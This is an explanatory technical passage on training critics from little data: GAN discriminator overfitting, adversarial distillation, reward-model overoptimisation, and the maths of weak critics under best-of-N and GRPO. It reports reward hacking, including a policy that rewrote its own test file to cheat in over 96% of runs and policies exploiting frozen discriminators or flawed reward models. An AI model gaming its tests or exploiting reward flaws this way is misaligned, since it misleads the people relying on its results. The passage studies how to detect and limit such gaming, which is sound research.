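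Karras and colleagues also looked at the gradients passed to the generator, which indicate how to change each pixel. With little data, these gradients became very simple as training went on. The discriminator came to depend on a few features, and the generator could get those right while producing images that otherwise made no sense. This is worse than a signal that fades to nothing, because the generator keeps changing in response to it.

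The discriminator in these experiments was updating throughout, so it always had fresh generated images to learn from. It still memorised the real examples because there were too few of them.

Karras and colleagues tested the remedy that the theory suggests, which is a smaller discriminator with fewer parameters to memorise with. They shrank the network's layers and found that this generally made the images worse and did not prevent overfitting. The result doesn't contradict the theorems, which give upper bounds on error and don't predict what a particular network will do. But it does mean that adjusting the number of parameters is a poor way to control overfitting in practice.

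### Two measures of overfitting

Karras and colleagues proposed two ways to measure how far memorisation has gone. Write D_train, D_validation and D_generated for the discriminator's logits on training images, held-out real images and generated images. The measures are

r_v = (mean D_train − mean D_validation) / (mean D_train − mean D_generated)

r_t = mean of sign(D_train)

The first measures where the discriminator's scores for held-out real images fall between its scores for training images and generated ones. A value of 0 means it scores held-out images like training images, and 1 means it scores them like generated images. The numerator alone is a common definition of a discriminator's generalisation gap, and dividing by the denominator keeps values comparable as the logits grow.

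The second measure, r_t, needs no held-out data. Each training image scores +1 if its logit is positive and −1 if negative, and r_t is the average of these scores. Karras and colleagues computed it over 256 images at a time. If 205 of them have positive logits and 51 have negative ones, r_t is (205 − 51)/256, or 0.60.

With invented values, an early and a late stage of training might look like this:

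| | Mean logit, training | Mean logit, held-out | Mean logit, generated | r_v | Training images with positive logits | r_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | +0.5 | +0.4 | −0.5 | 0.10 | 65% | 0.30 |
| Late | +2.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 | 0.75 | 95% | 0.90 |

In the late stage, the average held-out real image has a negative logit, so the discriminator classifies it as fake. A policy that produced images as good as the held-out ones would also score −1.0 on average, and the optimiser would push it to change.

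r_t is cheaper, but it can mislead. A discriminator facing a very bad generator can correctly give every training image a positive logit without memorising anything. Then r_t is 1 while r_v is close to 0. The two agree in these face experiments, where the generator was good enough that near-perfect separation was suspicious. A developer who starts with a policy far from the reference should spend some examples on measuring r_v.

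### Adaptive augmentation, and when it does harm

The remedy that worked was to distort the images. Adaptive discriminator augmentation applies random transformations, such as shifts, rotations and colour changes, to both real and generated images before the discriminator receives them. It applies each transformation with probability p, which is unrelated to the number of parameters. The discriminator almost never receives the same picture twice, so it has less opportunity to memorise individual ones.

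If the discriminator sees distorted images, the generator may learn to produce them. Karras and colleagues showed that this won't happen if the distributions of distorted real and generated images can match only when the original distributions match. Randomly rotating every image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees fails this condition, because the discriminator can't distinguish a generator that produces upright faces from one that produces sideways faces. If some images are left unrotated, upright faces become more common among the real images, and the generator can match them only by producing upright faces. Even blanking out 90% of images is acceptable in theory, because the remaining 10% still show the original distribution. In practice, they found leaks unlikely as long as p, the probability of applying each distortion, stayed below 0.8.

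The best value of p depended heavily on the amount of data. With 2,000 images, strong augmentation gave the best results. With 10,000, high values of p helped less. With 140,000 (the full set plus mirror images), every kind of augmentation made the results worse. Strong augmentation also slowed training. Augmentation hides information from the discriminator, which is worth doing only when the discriminator would otherwise use that information to memorise its examples.

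The adaptive method sets p from r_t. It starts with p = 0, and after every four batches it raises p by a small fixed amount if r_t is above 0.6 and lowers it if r_t is below. An r_t of 0.6 means that 80% of training images have positive logits. The step size lets p rise from 0 to 1 over about 500,000 images. The adaptive method did better than the best fixed p, which tended to be too strong early in training and too weak later.

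With the adaptive method, training converged for every subset size instead of getting worse. FID fell from 57.3 to 18.2 on 1,336 portraits from the Metropolitan Museum, and from 19.4 to 7.4 on about 5,000 photographs of dogs. But with 2,000 faces, the augmentation probability p rose past the safe limit, and FID began to worsen again after p passed about 0.5. Karras and colleagues say augmentation is no substitute for real data.

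Starting from a network already trained on another image collection also helped a great deal. On the museum portraits, pretraining without augmentation reduced a second measure, kernel inception distance, which is more reliable for small collections, from 35.7 to 3.2. Pretraining and augmentation together reduced it to 0.8. In similar tests on small sets of faces, however, a pretrained network without augmentation reached reasonable quality quickly and then got worse as training continued, because the discriminator could still memorise its examples.

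Later architectures have not removed the problem. De Mitri, Wang and Huber (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, a survey with its own benchmarks, still say that GAN performance deteriorates rapidly when data is limited.

### Text discriminators and the other shortage

Text discriminators have an advantage because developers build them from pretrained language models, but they can still end up relying on a few crude features. *Limitation Learning* (2025) trained a discriminator to tell human replies in dialogues from a policy's replies. It separated the two effectively, but its highest-scoring replies included some that were just a word and a question mark, and its lowest-scoring replies included some with only question marks. A few random sequences of tokens also scored highly. These flaws would have made the discriminator a bad target for heavy optimisation.

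Ye and colleagues used their method, Generative Adversarial Distillation, to train a student model to imitate a teacher, GPT-5-Chat, with 200,000 of the teacher's responses as reference examples. The student exploited a frozen discriminator after about 300 steps, while training with an updating one stayed stable. To build the frozen discriminator, the researchers first trained the student on the teacher's responses, then trained the discriminator for two epochs to distinguish the teacher's responses from that student's. Both discriminators had the same teacher data, but the frozen one had no examples of the very long responses the student later learned to write, so it had not been trained to score them low.

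An updating discriminator doesn't run short of those examples, because the policy keeps generating them. The faces were the reverse case, with unlimited generated images and too few real ones. Updating a discriminator therefore fixes a shortage of generated examples but not a shortage of real ones. Memorisation was also probably a smaller danger in this experiment, because training made only three passes over the teacher's responses, whereas a discriminator with 2,000 faces is shown each one about 250 times in every 500,000 images.

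The updating discriminator still needed a good start. Ye and colleagues compared versions of a 7-billion-parameter student, using scores from GPT-4o as the judge:

| Version | Main test set | Average of three other test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 48.7 | 48.3 |
| Ordinary training on the teacher's responses | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| Adversarial training | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| Adversarial training, discriminator not trained first | 49.0 | 47.7 |

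Without initial training for the discriminator, the student finished below its starting level on the other test sets. The differences are about a point, but they suggest that a discriminator that has not yet learned enough can harm the student early in training.

Making the discriminator larger than the student did not help either. A 3-billion-parameter student scored 47.8 on the main test set with a 7-billion-parameter discriminator and 48.9 with a discriminator its own size. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the balance between the two models. The larger discriminator's greater capacity to overfit could also explain it, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

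The word "stable" also needs some qualification. On the main test set, the 7-billion-parameter student's responses grew from 345 to 414 tokens on average, while the teacher's averaged 329. Updating the discriminator prevented runaway length, but the student still drifted away from the teacher's length, which is one of the easiest features to measure. The researchers also chose which checkpoint to report by GPT-4o score and an acceptable response length, so GPT-4o served as a second critic in deciding when to stop. But human judges preferred the adversarially trained students in most comparisons, which makes it unlikely that the gains came only from GPT-4o's scoring biases.

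A frozen discriminator can still help. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) used a discriminator to judge individual slices of a model's mathematical reasoning, alongside a reward for the correct final answer. Adding a frozen discriminator gave better results than the answer reward alone, and training the discriminator jointly with the model improved them further. The answer reward probably limited how far the model could exploit the frozen discriminator's mistakes.

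### Keeping old outputs

Constantly updating the discriminator on only the policy's latest outputs can also cause problems, because those outputs don't include mistakes that the policy has temporarily stopped making. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* keeps a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons between teacher and student responses. Each discriminator batch stays the same size, with half drawn from this pool and half from fresh outputs. The policy still learns only from fresh outputs.

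The paper's worked example shows how mixing in the student's recent outputs changes the ideal score. Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, while the current student does the reverse. The ideal score for A is then log 16, or 2.77, higher than for B. If the student's recent outputs were split evenly between A and B, mixing them in equal parts with its current outputs gives a contrasting distribution of 35% A and 65% B, and the gap falls to 2.01. A still scores higher, but a sudden shift in the student's behaviour has less influence on the reward.

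In experiments with 192,014 teacher responses and two student models, the pool raised average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points over fresh outputs alone, depending on the student and the judge. In one run of 748 updates, the researchers measured how often the discriminator ranked the teacher's response above the student's. With only fresh outputs, this accuracy fell below 50% six times, with a minimum of 41%. With the pool, it fell below 50% once, to 46%. When accuracy is below 50%, the discriminator ranks the student's response above the teacher's more often than not, so its rewards are likely to push the student in the wrong direction.

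The pool reduces noise but adds some bias, because old outputs no longer represent the current policy. In the paper's analysis, total error falls only if the reduction in variance exceeds the square of the bias. That condition is harder to meet if the policy changes quickly or the pool is very old.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses the under-trained discriminator and noisy reward that result from making only one discriminator update per policy update. It makes several instead, keeps old examples, and clips each reward to a fixed range so that an extreme score can't dominate. The extra updates help the discriminator keep up with the policy, but with a small reference set they also mean more passes over the same examples, which is how it begins to memorise them.

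### Giving the discriminator less to learn

Another approach is to reduce what the discriminator has to learn. *Right in the Right Way* multiplies the discriminator's output by a correctness check. A bug fix that fails its tests gets a reward of 0, and one that passes gets the discriminator's probability that a person wrote it. Since incorrect outputs always get 0, the discriminator only needs to train on correct ones. It can then learn style without also having to learn from examples what makes a program work.

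That second task appears to be much harder. With 22,000 human bug fixes as reference examples, training with a discriminator and without the correctness check made the policy's edits small and human-like but did not improve its accuracy. With the check, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% and the edits remained small. The result without the check is an example of the theory's "too small" failure, because the policy matched only what the discriminator could measure.

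The discriminator may also protect against a flawed correctness check. In one arithmetic task, the policy could cheat by rewriting its own test file. It cheated more than 96% of the time when trained on the check alone, compared with 1% when the reward included the discriminator. With the discriminator, cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell, even though 10% of the 15,000 demonstrations contained cheating. The researchers suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to recognise it as the policy's work.

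Developers can also restrict the discriminator's input. When the discriminator in *Right in the Right Way* received full stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the policy's stories varied widely during training. Giving it short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone made training more stable and improved the reward from a separate judge. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) likewise compares responses only on features the developer has chosen. This makes what Zhang and colleagues call the class of discriminators smaller by withholding particular distracting information instead of removing parameters. The policy can still drift in any property that the features leave out.

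None of these text experiments repeats the test Karras and colleagues ran on faces, because the main comparisons keep the number of reference examples fixed and change how the discriminator trains, what it receives or which outputs it learns from. They therefore don't show whether 200,000 teacher responses were far more than necessary or only just enough, or whether the updating discriminators would have stayed stable with 2,000. *Right in the Right Way* leaves training with limited demonstrations to future work. A developer with a small reference set can't determine a safe size from these results, but can hold some examples out of training and check whether the discriminator starts to score them like the policy's own outputs.

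## What happens when a reward model is trained on few comparisons?

Researchers have varied the number of examples used to train a reward model, optimised against each resulting model and measured what happened to quality, an experiment that is missing for text discriminators. Gao and colleagues did this first, and found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat guessing, regardless of model size. Above that level, more data led to higher gold reward and less overoptimisation.

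Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that newer models learn more from a small dataset, and that the source of the comparisons can matter more than their number, but they don't establish how few comparisons are enough today.

### The 2022 experiment

The base policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, already trained on human demonstrations. The gold model labelled pairs of this policy's outputs, always marking the one it scored higher as better, even when the scores were nearly tied. The training data therefore had none of the random label errors that human judges make.

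Gao and colleagues trained their smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised against each model with either best-of-N or proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Nearly all the reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty. In a separate test, adding one had the same effect on gold reward as stopping earlier.

One riddle from the experiment asks what is full of holes but still holds water. A reward model with 12 million parameters chose among the policy's answers:

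| N | Chosen answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The reward model picked the right answer from ten candidates, but from a hundred it picked a wrong one that it scored much higher. The gold model also made a mistake by scoring the pothole above the sponge. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many of them.

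Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-N averages with the formula given earlier, d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning they used a second formula:

gold reward = d(α − β log d)

The researchers chose the formulas to fit the curves rather than deriving them from a theory. But the best-of-N formula, which they settled on after seeing results up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

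With the number of comparisons fixed at 90,000, the coefficients changed smoothly with the reward model's size. For best-of-N, both α and β followed roughly logarithmic trends. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every size and only β changed. Two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters were too small to learn from even this many comparisons. Their accuracy stayed near chance, and the researchers excluded them.

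### Where the fitted curves peak and cross zero

The stopping point is where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-N the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak already described is at d = α/2β and has height α²/4β. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives the peak's location, α/2β, as the maximum gold score.) Break-even comes at four times the KL of the peak.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d. Setting it to zero gives

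stopping point: d = e^(α/β − 1)

At that point gold reward equals βd. The curve returns to zero when log d = α/β, which gives

break-even point: d = e^(α/β)

The second distance is e times the first, so break-even comes at e² (about 7.4) times the KL of the first. The ratios of 4 and 7.4 are the same for good and bad reward models. A worse reward model has a lower ratio of α to β, which brings both points closer to the base policy.

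As an example, take two reward models with α = 0.3. The better one has β = 0.10 and the worse one has β = 0.15. These values are invented, and the table shows what the reinforcement-learning formula predicts, in standard deviations of gold reward:

| KL (nats) | d | Better reward model | Worse reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| 7.4 | 2.7 | +0.54 | +0.41 (stopping point) |
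| 55 | 7.4 | +0.74 (stopping point) | 0.00 (break-even point) |
| 403 | 20.1 | 0.00 (break-even point) | −3.01 |

At 1 nat the two reward models look equally good. The better one gives its best result at 55 nats, but by then the worse one has lost everything it gained. A developer who found a good KL limit with plenty of data and reused it with a smaller dataset could therefore optimize too far.

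The reinforcement-learning stopping point is also very sensitive to β, because α/β appears in an exponent. Raising β by 50% cuts the KL at the stopping point by a factor of 7.4 in this example, compared with a factor of 2.25 in the best-of-N formula.

A developer can estimate α and β in these formulas only by measuring gold reward at several amounts of optimisation. The value of −3.01 is an extrapolation far past the peak and shouldn't be taken literally.

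The reinforcement-learning formula also fails near d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which makes the slope finite, but the new formula extrapolated much worse. As long as β is positive, the original formula predicts some gain from a small enough amount of optimisation, even if α is negative. It therefore can't describe a reward model that is useless from the first step, which is the case a developer with very little data most needs to recognise.

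### The threshold at about 2,000 comparisons

Gao and colleagues trained reward models of the same size on different numbers of comparisons. For best-of-N, they tested every combination of model size and dataset size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the held-out loss stayed close to 0.693, the loss from guessing. Above that number, models of every size improved with more data.

One possible explanation is that training on 2,000 comparisons involves too few updates to the model's weights. Gao and colleagues tested this by making four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons, which gives as many updates as one pass over 8,000. The losses below are averages across model sizes. The last column converts each loss to the accuracy of a reward model that is equally confident about every pair and right as often as its confidence implies.

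| Training data | Held-out loss | Equivalent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 0.693 | 50% |
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 | 56% |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 | 57% |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 | 64% |

The extra passes over the same comparisons did not change the gold reward after optimisation, while the extra data raised it substantially. The models lacked information that more training on the same comparisons could not supply. The researchers chose dataset sizes of 2,000 and 8,000 comparisons because performance rises sharply between them, so quadrupling a much larger dataset would probably help less.

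An accuracy of 56% is also hard to verify. The test takes about 430 held-out comparisons, so a developer with 2,000 in total would have to set aside more than a fifth of them to find out whether the reward model had learned anything.

Larger reward models did not need substantially fewer comparisons than smaller ones to pass the threshold, but they generally improved faster after it. This result contradicted some of Gao and colleagues' other internal findings, and they warned that it might be an artefact of their setup.

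The coefficients α and β also varied less regularly with the number of comparisons than with model size, so the experiment gives no formula for when to stop optimising against a reward model trained on, say, 5,000 comparisons. The researchers found weak evidence that two reward models with the same held-out loss withstand optimisation equally well, even if one is a large model trained on little data and the other a small model trained on more.

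Gao and colleagues don't say whether optimising against the reward models trained on the least data left the policy worse than the base policy. They write only that the near-chance losses are reflected in the gold scores after optimisation. Their plot of gold reward at N = 1,000 marks the approximate dataset size at which results first become better than random. Random selection would leave gold reward at the base policy's level, so this suggests little or no benefit below that size, but it doesn't rule out harm. A reward model can rank ordinary pairs at close to chance because its scores are noise, which is harmless, or because its correct and mistaken preferences roughly cancel out, in which case heavy optimisation may select outputs that the model wrongly prefers.

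In a comparison of only two policy sizes, overoptimisation did not start sooner with the larger policy. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher level, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

### Do newer models need fewer comparisons?

The threshold of 2,000 comparisons comes from GPT-3 models with at most 3 billion parameters. These models had already learned from ordinary text during pretraining, so the threshold is the number of comparisons they still needed afterward. Newer models start with more knowledge, and some developers also pretrain on preferences.

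Aouad and colleagues came closest to repeating the 2022 experiment. They trained ten 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-N reached with each one. This peak rose steadily with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which explained 99.2% of the variation between the models. Growth in proportion to the number of comparisons explained only 57%.

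They report no threshold. Judging by the spacing of their dataset sizes, about three of the ten models were trained on 2,000 comparisons or fewer, so a long flat stretch at the low end would have made the fit worse. This is some evidence that newer models can learn from less data, but it is hard to compare with the earlier result because every prompt supplied 300 comparisons. A training set of 1,800 therefore covered only six prompts, and the smallest set covered two and was used up in a single update. A set of 600 comparisons on 600 different prompts might give quite a different result.

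Recording only the peak also hides any harm from raising N past it. Aouad and colleagues used the gold model to find the best N for each reward model, so their curve shows what a small dataset can achieve when the best N is already known.

There is some evidence that larger models have an advantage when data is scarce. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) trained reward models of several sizes on PRISM, a dataset of preferences from many different users. Larger models generally did better, but the gap between sizes began to narrow as the dataset grew. This fits the internal findings that made Gao and colleagues doubt their result on model size.

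The clearest evidence on preference pretraining comes from Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*. They collected 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange and treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. After training on these votes, they fine-tuned on one of three ordinary preference datasets, with about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 comparisons. They also fine-tuned the same language model without the forum data. These are the accuracies for the 72-billion-parameter model, in per cent:

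| Test | 7,000 | 7,000 + forum | 100,000 | 100,000 + forum | 800,000 | 800,000 + forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting users' votes between chatbots | 64.8 | 66.7 | 65.1 | 66.9 | 68.1 | 68.9 |
| Picking correct maths answers | 69.9 | 77.2 | 72.8 | 78.2 | 79.4 | 83.0 |
| Picking correct code | 60.8 | 69.3 | 67.3 | 70.2 | 72.2 | 73.5 |
| Rejecting polished but wrong answers | 83.1 | 89.8 | 87.3 | 88.1 | 87.9 | 87.5 |
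| Picking the less harmful answer | 69.4 | 70.3 | 69.6 | 68.4 | 60.5 | 60.0 |

Even without the forum data, the model trained on 7,000 comparisons scored well above chance on every test in the table. The forum data helped most when the fine-tuning set was small. On code, it added 8.6 points with 7,000 comparisons and 1.3 points with 800,000. On all eight tests with objectively correct answers, the model with forum pretraining and 7,000 comparisons beat the model with 100,000 comparisons and no forum pretraining.

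The three datasets differ in source as well as size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Accuracy at picking the less harmful answer was about nine points lower with the largest dataset than with the smallest, and more data of the same kind would be unlikely to cause that. The smallest dataset, HelpSteer2, was labeled by trained annotators and carefully filtered, so 7,000 lower-quality comparisons might have worked less well.

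Wang and colleagues also used the reward models to choose among 64 outputs from another language model. They tested the chosen answers on Arena Hard, a benchmark scored by an AI judge. With 7-billion-parameter reward models, the scores were 65.9, 67.9 and 72.4 for the three dataset sizes, and forum pretraining raised the first to 70.3. The benefit therefore carried over to choosing answers, but best-of-64 is only about 3.2 nats of optimisation, and the experiment doesn't show how much optimisation it would take for answer quality to peak with any of these reward models.

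On held-out forum pairs where people preferred the longer answer, a reward model reached 82% accuracy very early in training. Where people preferred the shorter answer, its accuracy started at 57% and improved slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. Longer answers won more often in the forum data, so favouring length was a quick way to reduce the loss. A reward model trained on few comparisons may learn little more than to favour length, and its overall accuracy would not show how much of its success comes from doing so.

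Reward models can also be pretrained without votes. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models to recognise whether two outputs came from the same language model, then fine-tuned them on a small set of outputs that people had ranked. Their 7-billion-parameter model reached 81.0% preference accuracy on science and technology tasks, compared with 54.8% for the best earlier reward models. However, it scores an output by comparing it with a reference answer, which an ordinary reward model doesn't receive, so some of the improvement may come from that answer rather than the pretraining.

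None of these pretraining studies fine-tuned on as few as 2,000 comparisons. Wang and colleagues' smallest fine-tuning set had more than 6,000, and the earlier work on forum pretraining that they build on, by Askell and colleagues in 2021, used about 5,000 human comparisons. Preference pretraining clearly helps a reward model learn more from a small dataset, but these studies didn't test whether it makes 500 comparisons useful. Pretraining also still requires preference data, because it replaces expensive comparisons with millions of cheap ones.

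### More comparisons or better ones

Several experiments show that the number of comparisons alone can be misleading. Wang and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, each on 800,000 pairs from a different website. The StackExchange model predicted chatbot users' votes with 62.8% accuracy, compared with 60.2% for Quora and 55.1% for Reddit. The Reddit model was barely better than guessing on this test, even though it had 400 times as many pairs as the 2022 threshold.

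Comparisons can also be redundant without being identical. A ranking of five items gives ten pairs, but six of them can be inferred from the four consecutive pairs (first against second, second against third and so on). *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that a reward model trained on the inferable pairs as well had training accuracy near 90% but test accuracy below 60%, so the researchers kept only the consecutive pairs. As with the four passes over 2,000 comparisons, the extra examples added training without adding much information.

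Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of data quality against quantity in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They gathered 40 million public preference pairs, many labeled by language models, and used human annotators and AI judges to decide which labels to trust. In an early version with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the initial reward model. Performance kept rising as they added checked pairs. About 290,000 of the checked pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters, on average across six benchmarks.

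Liu and colleagues also measured how much different kinds of checking improved a reward model, which began with an average score of 71.0. Adding pairs that people had checked by reading only the conversation and the two answers raised the score to 71.4. When the annotators also had guidelines for each pair and could use search engines and other tools, it rose to 74.2. In a separate test, having AI judges check the labels without human examples added only 0.1.

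Some of the unchecked labels were probably backwards. Liu and colleagues took pairs that had failed their checks, swapped the preferred and rejected answers, and added them to the training data. This raised their best model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6. A reward model trained on backwards pairs learns to score the worse answer higher, and collecting more of them would reinforce the error.

Random errors are less damaging. Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiment with noisy labels that marked the worse output as better in about a third of comparisons, most often when the two were close in quality. The peak still rose with the number of comparisons, although less regularly, and the researchers suggest that such errors take more data to average out. The labels in the 2022 experiment had no such errors, which is a reason to treat 2,000 as a low estimate for human data.

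A dataset can also be large and accurate but cover the wrong subject. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters on 155,577 human comparisons from Arena, a public site where users vote between chatbots. On separate comparisons about science, mathematics and coding, its loss was 0.663. The 2022 reward models reached a similar loss, 0.655, with 8,000 comparisons, although the tests differ too much for a precise comparison.

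Driss and colleagues reduced the loss to 0.557 without adding comparisons to the training set. They gave each training comparison a weight and adjusted the weights to improve the trained model's performance on a target set from the subject of interest. To do this, they calculated how a small change in each weight would affect the final loss, then raised the weights of helpful comparisons and lowered those of harmful ones. The method needs good data for the target set, which contained 6,796 comparisons in this experiment.

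A much smaller target set can also work. Another test used 33,000 general comparisons and up to 6,796 from the target subject. For every number of target comparisons tried, using 250 to tune the weights and the rest for training gave a lower test loss than training on all of them. This gives a developer with a few thousand good comparisons and many doubtful ones a practical way to use both.

The same method made it useful to add AI-generated labels to human ones. Without weights, a reward model trained on 45,000 human comparisons was better than one trained on 110,000 comparisons labelled by Gemini 3 Flash, and better than one trained on both sets. With weights, the model trained on both sets was best. Driss and colleagues measured only the loss on held-out comparisons and did not optimise a policy against the reward models, so it isn't known how far the improvement would move the stopping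 point.

Liu and colleagues tested how well their reward models pick the best of N answers on five difficult sets of questions with checkable answers. The models chose better answers as N increased, over the whole range tested, except for the 1.7-billion-parameter model on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. So with 26 million checked pairs, the N at which best-of-N stops improving can be larger than the values used in an ordinary benchmark.

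### The same rise and fall without a reward model

Some developers avoid training a separate reward model by using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy itself on comparisons. DPO makes the preferred output more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the base policy. The increase in an output's likelihood serves as an implicit reward.

Training a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, doesn't prevent overoptimisation. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods. GPT-4 judged the summaries against human-written ones. As the policies moved further from the base policy, their win rates rose and then fell. The smallest policy began to overoptimise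 almost immediately, while the largest was more resistant.

The formula d(α − β log d) fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-N formula, fitted about as well as the first formula, so the results don't favour either of the two 2022 formulas.

When the KL constraint was weak, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter policies performed best a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data. Training on the remaining comparisons made them worse, even though those comparisons were new to them. In DPO, each additional comparison supplies information and moves the policy further from its starting point. A decline partway through training is therefore a sign of too much optimisation, and the remaining comparisons could still have made a separate reward model more accurate.

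## Why can a weak critic be worse than none?

A weak critic does harm when the policy can learn to repeat outputs that the critic wrongly scores highly. Errors unrelated to quality make optimisation less effective, but on average they don't make the policy worse than it was at the start. Both kinds of error can give almost the same held-out accuracy, so a reward model that ranks 60% of pairs correctly could be mildly useful or, under heavy optimisation, much worse than no critic.

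### Noise alone does not make a critic harmful

Suppose the gold reward of a policy's outputs follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The critic's score is the gold reward plus a normally distributed error that has nothing to do with quality. If ρ is the correlation between the score and the gold reward, the critic ranks a random pair correctly with probability

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

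A critic with 60% accuracy therefore has a correlation of sin(0.1π), or about 0.31. Its errors are about three times as large as the real differences in quality.

Choosing outputs by this critic's score still helps. The highest of 16 scores averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and the gold reward of the chosen output averages 0.31 times that, or 0.55. A perfect critic would gain 1.77. Raising N to 1,000 increases the weak critic's gain to 1.00, and the average gain is never negative for any N.

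This conclusion doesn't require a normal distribution. Among outputs with the same error, whatever its size, the better ones score higher, so best-of-N favours them. As long as the errors are independent of quality, the average gold reward can't fall below the base policy's. With errors this large, though, many individual choices are still poor.

### One error that the policy can find

Now add a single flaw. One output in a thousand belongs to a type with a gold reward of −3, such as a fluent answer that invents its sources, and the critic scores this type above everything else. Best-of-N then picks an output of this type whenever it draws one. The chance of drawing at least one is h = 1 − 0.999^N, and the average gold reward is

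gain = (1 − h) × 0.31 × m − 3h

where m is the average highest value among N draws from a standard normal distribution (1.77 for N = 16). The base policy's own average is −0.003, close enough to zero to ignore.

| N | Chance of drawing the bad type | Gain from the noisy critic | Gain with the flaw added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | +0.55 | +0.49 |
| 35 | 3.4% | +0.65 | +0.53 (stopping point) |
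| 100 | 9.5% | +0.77 | +0.42 |
| 200 | 18% | +0.85 | +0.15 |
| 300 | 26% | +0.89 | −0.12 |
| 1,000 | 63% | +1.00 | −1.53 |

At N = 16, the flaw does very little harm. The gain peaks near N = 35 and returns to zero at about N = 255. By N = 1,000, the policy would have performed far better without the critic.

The fall is also steeper than in the best-of-N formula that Gao and colleagues fitted, where break-even comes at four times the KL of the peak. Here the peak is at about 2.6 nats and break-even is at 4.5, less than twice as far. Reinforcement learning could reduce the gold reward further. A policy that produced only the bad type would have a gold reward of −3, yet its KL from the base policy would be only log 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

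The flaw barely lowers the critic's held-out accuracy, from 60% to 59.9%, because only about one pair in 500 contains an output of the bad type.

The amount of training data affects whether the critic can learn that this type is bad. A set of 100 comparisons contains 200 outputs and has an 18% chance of including at least one of the bad type. With 2,000 comparisons, the chance is 98%, and the average number of such outputs is four. Four examples may not be enough to correct the score, and a well-pretrained critic might score the type low without any. But a critic trained on 100 comparisons will usually have seen no examples of it.

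Optimisation with best-of-200 draws 200 outputs for each prompt, as many as the whole set of 100 comparisons contains. Over 100 prompts, it draws 20,000. About 20 of those will be of the bad type, and the critic will prefer every one of them.

### The sign of J

Some critics only accept or reject an output, giving a reward of 1 or 0. A common way to train on such rewards is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, it samples a group of outputs, subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the output's advantage, and the sign of the advantage determines whether training makes the output more or less likely.

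Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how random errors affect this kind of training. Let TPR be the critic's true positive rate, the probability that it accepts a good output, and FPR its false positive rate, the probability that it accepts a bad one. Youden's index is the difference, J = TPR − FPR. If the policy produces a bad output with probability p, the average reward is

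q = TPR × (1 − p) + FPR × p = TPR − Jp

and the standard deviation of the reward is σ = √(q(1 − q)). The average advantages are then

good output: (TPR − q)/σ = Jp/σ

bad output: (FPR − q)/σ = −J(1 − p)/σ

The average advantage of good outputs is higher than that of bad ones by J/σ, where J is the critic's true positive rate (TPR) minus its false positive rate (FPR), and σ is the standard deviation of its pass/fail rewards. With a TPR of 70%, an FPR of 50% and a policy that is wrong 80% of the time, the critic passes a fraction q = 0.54 of outputs, and σ is about 0.50. Good outputs then have an average advantage of +0.32 and bad ones −0.08.

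Rad and colleagues then turned the gap into a rate of change for p, with η as the learning rate:

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

One factor of p(1 − p) is there because the optimiser can only compare good and bad outputs if the policy produces both. The other is there because a probability near 0 or 1 responds only slightly to a change in the underlying logit. Everything in the formula except J is positive, so the sign of J alone decides the direction:

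- If J is above zero, bad outputs become rarer and the policy learns.
- If J is zero, there is no systematic change, and the policy drifts at random because each group is a small sample.
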